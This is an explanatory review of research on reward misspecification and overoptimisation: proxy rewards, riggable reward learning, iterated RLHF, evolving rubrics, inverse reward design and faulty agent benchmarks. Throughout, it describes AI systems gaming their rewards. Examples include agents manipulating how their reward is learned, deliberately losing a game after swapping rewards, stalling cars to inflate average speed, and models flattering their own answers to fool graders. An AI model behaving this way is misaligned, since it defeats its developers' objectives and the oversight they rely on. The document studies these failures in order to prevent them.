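Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, a preprint, apply a classic result about employees to AI agents. In 1991, the economists Holmström and Milgrom showed that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang start from five axioms:

- The work has more than one quality that matters.
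- The evaluation covers fewer qualities than matter.
- The agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has limited effort to spend.
- Tools used together create qualities that neither tool has alone, such as whether the result of a search was the right input for a calculation.

Wang and Huang model an agent that follows the evaluation to a degree $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, and otherwise does what its user wants. If the user gives a quality the weight $w$ and the evaluation gives it the weight $r$, the agent acts as if the weight were $\lambda r + (1 - \lambda)w$. For a quality that the evaluation doesn't cover, $r = 0$, so the weight is $(1 - \lambda)w$. They prove that the agent never puts more effort into the uncovered qualities than the user would want, and usually puts in less.

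For example, suppose a coding agent has 90 minutes to divide between making a program correct, fast and readable. The user cares equally about all three, and each quality grows with the square root of the time spent on it, so the ideal is 30 minutes each. If the tests cover only correctness and speed, with the user's weights, and $\lambda$ is one half, the agent spends 40 minutes on each of those and 10 on readability. Readability falls by about 42%, but the sum of the three qualities falls by only about 4%. The theorem proves that there will be a loss, but the loss may be small.

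Wang and Huang say that no alignment researcher should deny their axioms. The second axiom is that evaluations are incomplete. Wang and Huang derive consequences from this claim, but their paper can't count as evidence for it because they assume it.

Wang and Huang also want developers to calculate a distortion index before deployment. The index divides the weight the agent acts on by the weight the user gives. Experts or users can estimate $w$, and developers can often obtain $r$ by checking how the reward model's score responds to small changes. To find $\lambda$, they have to compare the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation, so they need some outputs first.

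Uncovered qualities all have the same index, $1 - \lambda$, so a team can't use the index to decide which of them to cover next. The index can also be above 1, which according to the paper means too much effort, for a quality that gets too little. Suppose the coding tests give correctness a weight of 2 and speed a weight of 4, while the user gives each a weight of 1. The index is above 1 for both, but the agent spends 64 minutes on speed and only 23 on correctness, fewer than the 30 that the user wants. Effort is limited, so whether a quality gets too much depends on how its weight compares with the other weights as well as with the user's.

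Wang and Huang's most striking claim is that coverage shrinks towards zero as an agent gets more tools. With $T$ tools, they assume that the number of qualities is at least

$$T + \alpha\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of tool pairs that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools produce 55 qualities and 100 tools produce 5,050. A team that writes five checks per tool covers 91% of the qualities in the first case and 10% in the second.

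This depends on $\alpha$ staying the same as the number of tools grows. If each tool interacts with only ten others, however many tools there are, an agent has six qualities per tool, and a team that writes five checks per tool always covers 83% of them. One check of the final result can also cover many interactions. For instance, if an invoice appears in the accounts with the right total, the tools that read it and recorded it have presumably worked together.

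Wang and Huang reply that a single overall score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, but a single score can depend on many qualities. In their model, the user's total benefit is one number, and an agent trained on that number would divide its effort perfectly. Teams struggle because they can't build such a score, not because they have only one. Wang and Huang suggest a test of their claim, which they haven't run, in which researchers would give the same model more and more tools and measure the qualities that the evaluation leaves out.

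### Goals that a simple reward can't express

In the models so far, a correct objective exists and the designer merely fails to write it down. Cross and colleagues note that researchers dispute whether maximising a reward can capture everything people want.

The dispute is partly about what a reward is allowed to depend on. Markov rewards, which depend only on the current situation and action, can't express every ranking of behaviours, and the invoice agent provides a simple case. Suppose that the company accepts dates with either the day or the month first, as long as the agent is consistent. The agent enters two invoices, and the reward scores each entry separately. Let $d_1$ and $m_1$ be the rewards for the two formats on the first invoice, and $d_2$ and $m_2$ those on the second. To favour consistency, both $d_1 + d_2$ and $m_1 + m_2$ would have to be larger than both $d_1 + m_2$ and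 $m_1 + d_2$. But

$$(d_1 + d_2) + (m_1 + m_2) = (d_1 + m_2) + (m_1 + d_2)$$

so no choice of numbers works. Watching the agent and adjusting the numbers wouldn't help, however long the designer kept at it.

The designer can solve the problem by making the score for the second entry depend on the format of the first. The company's goal was clear, and only the form of the reward was too narrow. This limit affects evaluations of agents less, because a grader that reads the whole transcript can check for consistency.

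Some goals might still be impossible to express as a sum of rewards, even if the rewards can depend on everything that has happened. A designer could in principle check whether a goal meets the conditions in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* before seeing any output.

### Agents that influence the reward they learn

If a reward can change while a system is running, the system may be able to affect the change. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward while maximising it. In its example, a child asks a parent which career to choose and treats the first answer as final. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can get the reward of 10 by asking the mother.

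Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change, on average, which reward it ends up with. They tested such agents in a small grid with a parent on either side, money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. Agents lost 0.1 reward for each step. The researchers counted the mother's answer as correct.

In one version, the agent could predict with certainty that both parents would say "doctor", and it learned not to ask. Until it asked, it treated the two careers as equally likely to be right, so it calculated an expected reward of 4.9 for going straight to the money. Under the correct reward function, it earned −0.1. In another version, the agent could predict with certainty that the mother would say "banker", but it still walked over to ask her before collecting the money, because the money would count in full only after she answered. It earned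 9.5 instead of the 9.9 it would have earned by going directly.

An agent can also manipulate a process that isn't riggable. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it earns one if its side loses instead. The chance that it is rewarded for a white win is one half whether or not it swaps. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps.

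The safest learning processes in the paper are uninfluenceable, meaning that the reward depends only on facts outside the agent's control. For example, a designer might tell the agent to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago. If the designer instead says "the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour", the agent can write the reward itself. Armstrong and colleagues show that designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing the reward on what would have happened under some fixed behaviour. In the envelope example, the agent would maximise the reward that somebody would have written if nobody had switched the agent on.

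This is in tension with the case for updating. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process people can modify while the agent runs is almost certainly riggable, and that designers must settle a lot in advance to avoid this. In the career example, they would have to define "asking" and "parent". Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell likewise say that their results depend on the robot not obstructing changes to its proxy. Designers who want to change the reward after the agent starts may therefore have to set the rules for doing so beforehand.

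The danger is greatest when an agent can foresee updates to its reward and gains from influencing them. Most developers train a system on a fixed reward, stop, change the reward and train again, so the system gets no reward during training for influencing the next version. By contrast, a system that kept learning during use from the ratings of the people it talks to could get more reward by changing what those people ask for.

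### Learning and a changing world

Designers sometimes revise a reward because they have learned what they wanted all along, or because circumstances have changed. In the recommender example, the designers know their utility function throughout, and it doesn't change. They should stop rewarding $A + B$ at (5, 5, 5, 5) because the robot has changed the state of the world.

Some changes that affect a reward come from outside the system. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade et al., 2025) applies the theory of incomplete contracts to language models and argues that rewards have to adapt as contexts evolve. Its example is a rule against "harmful bias", whose meaning depends on what people in a given setting consider harmful or biased.

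A team can tell the two reasons apart by asking whether it would apply the new rule to old cases. Suppose a company penalises its chatbot for insults and adds a word to the list in 2026. If the word was already insulting in 2024 and nobody on the team knew, the 2024 scores were wrong, and the team should correct them before comparing versions of the chatbot. If people started using the word as an insult in 2025, the 2024 scores were correct at the time.

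Asking more people before release could have revealed an existing insult, but for insults coined later, the team could at best schedule regular reviews of the list. Teams can sometimes predict changes their own system will cause. For example, the recommender's designers could have worked out from the limits on attention and screen space that ad revenue would eventually grow at the expense of diversity and well-being.

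## Training experiments with fixed and updated rewards

The recommender's designers could calculate how much they lost by using a proxy because they knew exactly what they wanted. Researchers can create the same situation in an experiment by choosing the true objective themselves, training a system on a proxy, and scoring the result on both. They can also change the proxy partway through and measure how much that helps.

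### Faulty rewards and larger agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They then trained agents with neural networks of different sizes on each reward.

| Simulation | Fault in the proxy | Did the true reward fall as agents grew? |
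|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes, abruptly |
| COVID | Too small a penalty for illness | No |
| COVID | No penalty for political cost | Yes, abruptly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
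| Riverraid | An added penalty for shooting | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Yes, gradually |

In the third traffic task, the agent controls cars that join a highway from a ramp. Small agents merged and slowed the other traffic slightly. Above a certain size, agents stopped on the ramp and stayed there. A hypothetical case shows how stopping can raise a reward based on average speed. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, and one more car wants to join. If it merges, all 21 slow to 25. If it stays on the ramp, the average speed is 20 × 30 / 21, or 28.6, but one driver never reaches their destination.

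A designer could have found this fault without training an agent, by asking what raises average speed. Testing the reward on a small agent wouldn't have revealed it, because small agents merged. A team that checks its reward on a small model and then trains a much larger one therefore has to check the reward again.

Comparing the proxy with the true reward beforehand wouldn't have been enough either. Pan and colleagues found that the two were positively correlated in most cases, including some in which training on the proxy lowered the true reward.

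The researchers made all nine rewards faulty on purpose, so the five failures don't show how often real designers' rewards fail. Some of the verdicts are also debatable. The Riverraid proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement did no harm as agents got larger, but when the researchers trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward rose and then fell. In the insulin task, larger agents lowered the patient's health risk, but Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they take the view of a patient who wants the cheapest treatment. At their prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, extra insulin saves money only if it prevents at least one visit per 4,200 units or so. A patient with good insurance might consider the proxy the right objective.

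The researchers also tried to detect bad agents without using the true reward, by measuring how differently an agent acts from a smaller, trusted one. They report three such detectors. Each detector, on at least one task, ranked a bad agent as more suspicious than a good one less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### Overoptimisation curves

For language models, people's judgements usually define the true objective, and researchers need a great many of them to track a model's performance on it during training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and used 90,000 of the comparisons to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

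They then optimised a language model against each proxy with reinforcement learning and, separately, with best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

To measure how far optimisation had gone, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the optimised model with the original:

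$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}\right]$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the optimised model gives the answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{init}}(y)$ is the probability that the original model gives it. If the optimised model is ten times as likely as the original to give each of its answers, the divergence is $\log 10$, or 2.3. For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so choosing from 1,000 answers gives 5.9 and choosing from 60,000 gives 10.

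Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas in $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ fit the gain in gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes how much optimisation helps early on, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the benefit wears off. Both differ between the two methods. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it accurately predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement-learning formula is less reliable very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

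### Where to stop

The best stopping point is where the curve is flat. Setting the slope of each formula to zero gives

$$d^{*}_{\text{best-of-}n} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad d^{*}_{\text{RL}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gain from best-of-$n$ peaks at $d = 2$, which means choosing from about 147 answers, and falls to zero at $d = 4$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gain from reinforcement learning peaks at 1.36 when $d = 2.72$ and falls to zero at $d = 7.39$.

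The proxy's score keeps rising past the peak, so a developer needs some human judgements during training to find it. Dividing the reinforcement-learning formula by $d$ gives $R/d = \alpha - \beta \log d$, which is a straight line when plotted against $\log d$. In the made-up example, people would measure a gain of 1.00 at $d = 1$ and 1.31 at $d = 2$. Those two points determine the line, so the developer could work out that the peak is at $d = 2.72$ before training reaches it. Real ratings are noisy, so a developer would want more than two points.

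So a developer can often choose the stopping point before release, but only after seeing outputs. Earlier projects may help predict it. Gao and colleagues found that $\beta$ falls smoothly as the proxy reward model gets larger and that $\alpha$ barely changes in reinforcement learning. A team could therefore use runs with small reward models to forecast the peak for a large one.

Many developers instead rely on a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In these experiments, the penalty made training stop earlier on the same curve but did not raise the peak. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

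They also found that a language model of 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one of 1.2 billion, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' traffic experiment, where size made the difference and the larger agents found a different way to drive. But the language model comparison covered only two sizes, and the larger model didn't move as far from its starting point in the same number of training steps.

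Later work has found similar limits in methods that skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) adds the amount of training data to the picture. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of $K$, performance grows roughly in proportion to

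$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Once $K$ passes a level that depends on $\log M$, further optimisation doesn't help. Doubling the gain requires four times the divergence and raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, so a team that started with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion. If this holds generally, collecting more comparisons before training is a slow way to make a fixed reward safe to optimise.

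### A model in place of people

The gold model lets researchers measure overoptimisation precisely, but it is a poor substitute for people in some respects. It always ranks the same pair of answers the same way, and its scoring doesn't change however many outputs it evaluates, so criteria drift can't occur. Every revision in such an experiment therefore corrects errors in an approximation of a fixed objective, rather than adding a newly discovered criterion or reflecting a change of mind.

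Gao and colleagues point out that their setup also leaves out the difference between what people choose and what they want. In an earlier experiment they mention, people rewarded a robotic hand for grasping a ball, and it learned to only appear to grasp it. A gold model trained on those people's choices would have given this behaviour a high score. The curves therefore measure only part of the harm optimisation can do.

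The gold and proxy models may also make similar mistakes, since both start from similar language models. A shared mistake doesn't show up as a gap between their scores. The 2024 work on direct methods used GPT-4 to judge quality, which has the same weakness if GPT-4 and the people who made the comparisons share a bias, such as a bias toward long answers.

### What updating should achieve

Training a language model against a reward model is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In iterated RLHF, developers collect new comparisons of the latest model's answers, retrain the reward model on them, and continue training the language model.

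Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If a developer covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, every stage gains $R_{\text{RL}}(d/k)$. Adding the stages gives

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

With the same made-up values as before ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$), the predictions are as follows.

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | Gain with one reward model | Predicted gain with four |
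|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.69 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 | 2.69 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 | 4.00 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0.00 | 5.12 |
| 10.9 | 118 | −2.10 | 5.44 |

With four reward models, the peak is four times as far away and four times as high. In general, the formula predicts that using $k$ reward models multiplies the best possible gain by $k$, with no limit. This is implausible because it assumes that the tenth reward model helps as much as the first, and it relies on the steep start of the curve, where the formula is least reliable. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of stages but did not test this.

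### Four rounds of new comparisons

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran such a test in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used a language model with 410 million parameters, proxy reward models with 70 or 160 million, and a gold model with 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the gold model compared pairs of answers that the latest language model gave to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a new reward model and optimised the language model against it for 6,000 steps. The first round is the baseline because it is ordinary RLHF with a fixed reward.

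In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and ended up below that of the original model. The researchers then tried several ways of combining the rounds' comparisons, restarting from the original language model each time. By the fourth round, all of these methods kept the gold score positive even at high divergence. But the gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

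The best results came from training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far. Either newer answers or more data could explain this, since the fourth reward model was trained on comparisons of newer answers but also on four times as much data as the first. A fixed reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons of the original model's answers would have been a fairer baseline. The researchers also ran a version that used only the latest 1,000 comparisons, and it avoided the collapse too. So new outputs helped even without more data, though the researchers ran this version only four times instead of the usual eight.

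Results also depended on which model each round of training started from. Restarting from the original language model was the most reliable choice. When the researchers continued from the previous round's model, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth. Starting from a blend of older and newer models worked better than continuing, but it didn't fix the worst runs.

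Gao and colleagues' formula describes continuing to train the same model after the reward is updated, which did worst here. The formula may still be right for short stages, because Wolf and colleagues trained well past the peak in each round. A new reward can't always undo what a language model learned from the old one, so a team that plans to update its reward later should keep a copy of the model from before training.

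The models are very small, and all the instructions came from a single dataset. The language model's answers changed between rounds, but no user changed their requests in response. Updating a reward during training is therefore different from learning from deployment, as OpenAI did in 2025 after it changed GPT-4o's reward and the new version drew complaints.

### Rubrics that grow during training

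A rubric is easier to update than a reward model because developers can just add a line. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a rubric that might need one. For a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, it awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that mentions this gets full marks whether it adds an irrelevant fact about acidity or the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, because the rubric has no line for either. Models trained on rubrics also learn to praise their own answers, with phrases like "The following advice is the most relevant", which can fool a model grader.

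The baseline was a language model with 7 billion parameters, trained on fixed, human-written rubrics. In the updated version, the current model and an earlier one each answered the same question before every training step. Another model, o3-mini, compared eight such pairs of answers, listed differences that the rubric didn't cover, and turned them into new weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, it added about eight criteria per question. The grader then scored answers on both the old and new criteria.

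The researchers also tried adding criteria based on single answers from the original model, without comparing answers. For the paired method, the table shows results from the version that compares the current model with the one from the previous step.

| Test | Before training | Fixed human rubrics | Criteria added from single answers | Criteria added from pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 30.0% | 46.4% | 48.1% | 55.0% |
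| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 28.2% | 28.0% | 29.4% | 30.4% |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 50.0% | 52.4% | 51.1% | 56.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond, accuracy | 34.7% | 36.2% | 33.6% | 38.1% |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 79.2% | 79.9% | 78.3% | 80.5% |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a model to judge which of two answers is better. GPQA-Diamond and GSM8K consist of science and maths questions with known answers. The researchers trained separate models on general rubrics for the first two tests and on expert rubrics for the last two.

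Updating the rubrics raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 8.6 points over fixed rubrics. But model judges tend to favour long answers, and correcting for length shrinks the improvement to 2.4 points. By the same corrected measure, training on the fixed rubrics produced no improvement. On questions with known answers, updating added 1.9 points on GPQA-Diamond (about four of its 198 questions) and 0.6 on GSM8K. Updating seems to have helped, but by much less than the uncorrected 8.6 points.

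Training with criteria drawn from single answers made the model worse on both sets of questions with known answers, even compared with the untrained model. But on held-out rubrics written by human experts, it scored 40.9, higher than the 39.2 of the model trained on fixed rubrics. A developer who looked only at the rubric scores would have mistaken the revision for an improvement, so a team needs some measure outside the rubric to notice when added criteria do harm.

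Rezaei and colleagues give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. They prove that the difference between the training step a designer would want and the actual step is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. The proof assumes that the criteria already in the rubric have the right weights. That may not be true when o3-mini invents a criterion and guesses its weight, and theorems about proxies show how much damage a wrong weight can do.

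The experiment also can't separate the benefit of updating the rubric during training from the benefit of having a longer rubric. That would have required comparing pairs of the original model's answers before training, adding the resulting criteria once, and then leaving the rubric fixed. The experiment doesn't show whether the gains level off either, because both versions of the paired method kept adding criteria through all three passes over the data. If the criteria added in the last pass contributed little, a team could stop revising sooner.

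*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) improves rubrics before training by comparing versions of each one on synthetic pairs of answers. Language models trained on the improved rubrics did better, so revising a rubric seems to bring some of its benefit even before the trained model has produced any outputs. The method relies on a model to judge which answers are better, and the paper warns that this model may misjudge answers it can't check, such as complex code.

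### A written reward as evidence

All these updates replace or extend the written reward. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed leaving it as it is and changing how a robot uses it. In their example, an engineer called Alice designs a reward for a robot that has to cross grass and dirt. She never considers lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it. A robot that follows the reward literally may drive straight into lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues want the robot to treat the reward as evidence of what Alice wanted in the places she had in mind. They express this with Bayes' rule:

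$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\!\left(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde{\phi}\right)}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\; P(w)$$

Here $\tilde{w}$ is the list of weights that Alice wrote, such as a penalty for each step on grass, and $\tilde{M}$ is the environment she wrote it for. The robot considers many guesses $w$ about the weights she really wants, and $P(w)$ is how plausible each guess was to begin with. The vector $\tilde{\phi}$ counts what a robot following Alice's reward would do in $\tilde{M}$, such as the steps it would take on each kind of ground, so $w^{\top}\tilde{\phi}$ is how good that behaviour would be if the guess were right. The number $\beta$ describes how good Alice is at designing rewards and is unrelated to the $\beta$ in the overoptimisation curves. $\tilde{Z}(w)$ adds up the same exponential for every reward she could have written. A guess therefore becomes more likely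 if, judged by that guess, Alice's reward leads to better behaviour than the alternatives would.

Since $\tilde{M}$ contains no lava, the weight on lava is multiplied by zero in $w^{\top}\tilde{\phi}$ and in every term of $\tilde{Z}(w)$, so Alice's reward provides no evidence about that weight. The robot becomes fairly sure about the weight on grass but remains as unsure about the weight on lava as it was at the start.

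The robot then picks the route with the best worst case. Suppose it loses 1 point for each step on dirt, and the direct route has four steps on dirt and two on lava, while a detour has ten steps on dirt. If lava has no penalty, as in Alice's reward, the robot loses 4 points on the direct route and 10 on the detour, so it takes the direct route. If it allows for a loss of up to 20 points per step on lava, it could lose 44 points on the direct route, so it takes the detour.

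Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on simulated maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a sensor for each kind of ground, including lava. In a harder version, it had only 50 raw measurements per square, none of which stood for lava. In both, robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that followed the reward literally. All the robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. Robots that followed the reward literally did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. Inverse reward design did worse because it had to reason about behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which is harder to match with a simple weighting of the raw measurements.

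The method makes the robot cautious about anything unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would avoid even a giant pot of gold if Alice hadn't thought of one. They suggest that the robot could ask her about such cases, but that would amount to revising the reward.

The experiment used no human designers, and real ones may make mistakes that the formula doesn't allow for. Someone also has to specify several things in advance, including the environments Alice had in mind, the range of rewards she might have wanted and how good she is at writing them. Alice no longer has to list every danger, but the range of rewards she supplies has to account for the ones she forgot. If it doesn't include a reward close to the true one, the method can't be expected to work.

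### Searching for failures before release

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, use the same kind of inference to choose what to ask the designer. Designers who work by trial and error may find some of a reward's failures only after release. Their method searches a large collection of simulated environments for a useful one, and the designer provides a reward that works there. The method then updates its estimate of the true reward and searches again.

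An environment is useful if the designer's answer would remove a lot of uncertainty. With $H$ for uncertainty about the true weights $w$, measured as entropy, the method picks the environment $M$ with the largest value of

$$H(w) - \mathbb{E}\left[H(w \mid \text{the designer's reward for } M)\right]$$

For example, suppose two rewards for a self-driving car are equally likely to be right and differ only in how far the car should stay from traffic cones. On a road without cones, both produce the same driving, so asking the designer gives no information. On a narrow road with cones, a clear answer would show which reward is right and give one bit of information.

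He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane. The reward combined six features, such as progress and distance from other vehicles. They compared their method of choosing the next environment with choosing at random and with choosing the hardest one available, meaning the one where other cars and cones were closest. With simulated designers whose true reward the researchers knew, their method recovered a good reward faster than either alternative. The difference was statistically significant across six starting sets of environments.

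They then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds with each method. Since nobody knew the experts' true rewards, the researchers counted violations of seven rules, such as colliding, leaving the road or stopping. Rewards designed with the researchers' method led to the fewest violations on average in environments the experts hadn't seen.

Some of the most useful environments looked easy. One, a nearly empty road with two other cars, led to a crash. Choosing the hardest environments instead tended to produce similar crowded scenes that the experts had already dealt with. The method also found near misses with other vehicles that the experts rated as bad driving, although the car had broken none of the seven rules. The list of violations that the researchers wrote to measure the results was therefore incomplete too.

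This is good evidence that a team can make some revisions before release that it would otherwise make afterwards. It also has an advantage over the other methods of updating because people made the judgements. But the search covers only environments that the team can simulate. He and Dragan assume that these include everything the car will meet on the road, and warn that the car may otherwise fail in ways nobody anticipated. In their simulation, other cars always drive straight ahead at a constant speed. Real drivers might learn that the car always gives way and start cutting in front of it, which a search of those simulations would not reveal.

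## Audits of agent benchmarks after release

Audits of published benchmarks can show what experts miss when they write tasks and graders in advance. After a benchmark's release, developers run increasingly strong models on it, and people who examine the failures sometimes find that the grader marked a correct solution wrong. Auditors probably pick benchmarks whose results already look odd, so the error rates they report may not be typical.

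### How many problems had faults

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software. Each problem is based on a reported bug in one of 12 open-source Python projects that a programmer has already fixed and supplied tests for. The model gets the bug report and the old code but not the tests. It succeeds if its fix passes those tests without breaking anything that worked before.

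Some of SWE-bench's original tests rejected correct fixes. In 2024, OpenAI therefore had engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three to each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), progress later slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the problems were responsible, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of these problems.

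OpenAI found faulty tests in 59.4% of the problems it audited, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that o3 often failed, and faulty tests make failure more likely. Nobody audited the other 362 problems in the same way. Since o3 solved those consistently, few of them can have tests that reject most correct fixes, but some may have tests that accept wrong ones, so the 16% is a minimum.

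OpenAI has an interest in blaming the tests for its models' failures, though it published examples that any programmer can check. It advised developers to switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the tasks, and OpenAI had these reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final judgement, identifying 200 as broken (27.4% of the 731). Five engineers looked at each flagged task in the other review and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks are broken.

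The 30% figure refers to the whole public set, but the two reviews didn't cover the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. If 30% of tasks are broken and a model fails only 19.7% of all tasks, it must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the set. Some tests on SWE-bench Pro accept incomplete fixes. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Faults can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, and the 30% figure doesn't show whether the overall score is too high or too low.

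### Faults that a careful check could have caught

In about 49 of the 82 faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified, the tests accept only a particular way of writing the fix. In one problem, the task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the original programmer wrote but which isn't in the problem description, so a model that solves the problem without a function of that name fails. In about 26 others, the tests check for something that isn't in the description. One of these descriptions covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the programmer had fixed three faults at once and the tests cover all of them.

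Designers could have found both faults without a language model. A short program could list the names the tests import and check whether each appears in the description or the existing code. It isn't clear why three reviewers per problem missed the faults. Perhaps the tests looked reasonable next to the fixes they accompanied, and reviewers had to imagine a different correct fix to see the fault, whereas by 2026 models had produced many such fixes.

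Anthropic describes similar mistakes elsewhere. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical tasks such as building a Linux kernel, found that a task might ask for a script without saying where to save it, even though the tests checked only one location. Several tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, told the agent to reach a certain score but gave credit only for exceeding it. Models that stopped at the stated score, including Claude, therefore failed, while those that ignored the instruction did better.

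Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution, a known correct answer that passes every grader. This would catch a test that nothing can pass, but it could miss METR's mistake, because a reference solution that scores well above 90 passes whether the grader requires "at least 90" or "more than 90". To catch that mistake, the designer would also have to submit an answer that scores exactly 90.

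CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, shows how a sensible precaution can fail. Its designers knew that results can vary between runs. They ran each task three times by hand and accepted answers within a 95% prediction interval, a range meant to contain the next result 95% of the time. For three results with average $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$, the usual formula is

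$$\bar{x} \pm 4.97\,s$$

If the three runs of a CORE-Bench task give 81, 82 and 83, the grader accepts anything from about 77 to 87. If all three give 96.124991, there is no spread between runs, and the grader accepts only that number. This may be why the benchmark rejected 96.12, the example Anthropic gives. A designer could have found the fault by submitting a correct answer after rounding it. CORE-Bench also had ambiguous instructions and some tasks whose results depended on chance and could not be reproduced exactly.

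Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95%, but corrected grading explains only part of the increase. The first score came from the benchmark's standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. The model scored 78% with Claude Code, a less restrictive scaffold from Anthropic. The change of scaffold thus added 36 points and the corrections about 17, though the split might have been different if the testers had corrected the grading first. The benchmark's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, now lists the benchmark as solved.

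The designers could hardly have chosen the better scaffold in advance, because an earlier model, Opus 4.1, did better with the standard scaffold than with Claude Code.

### Errors in FrontierMath

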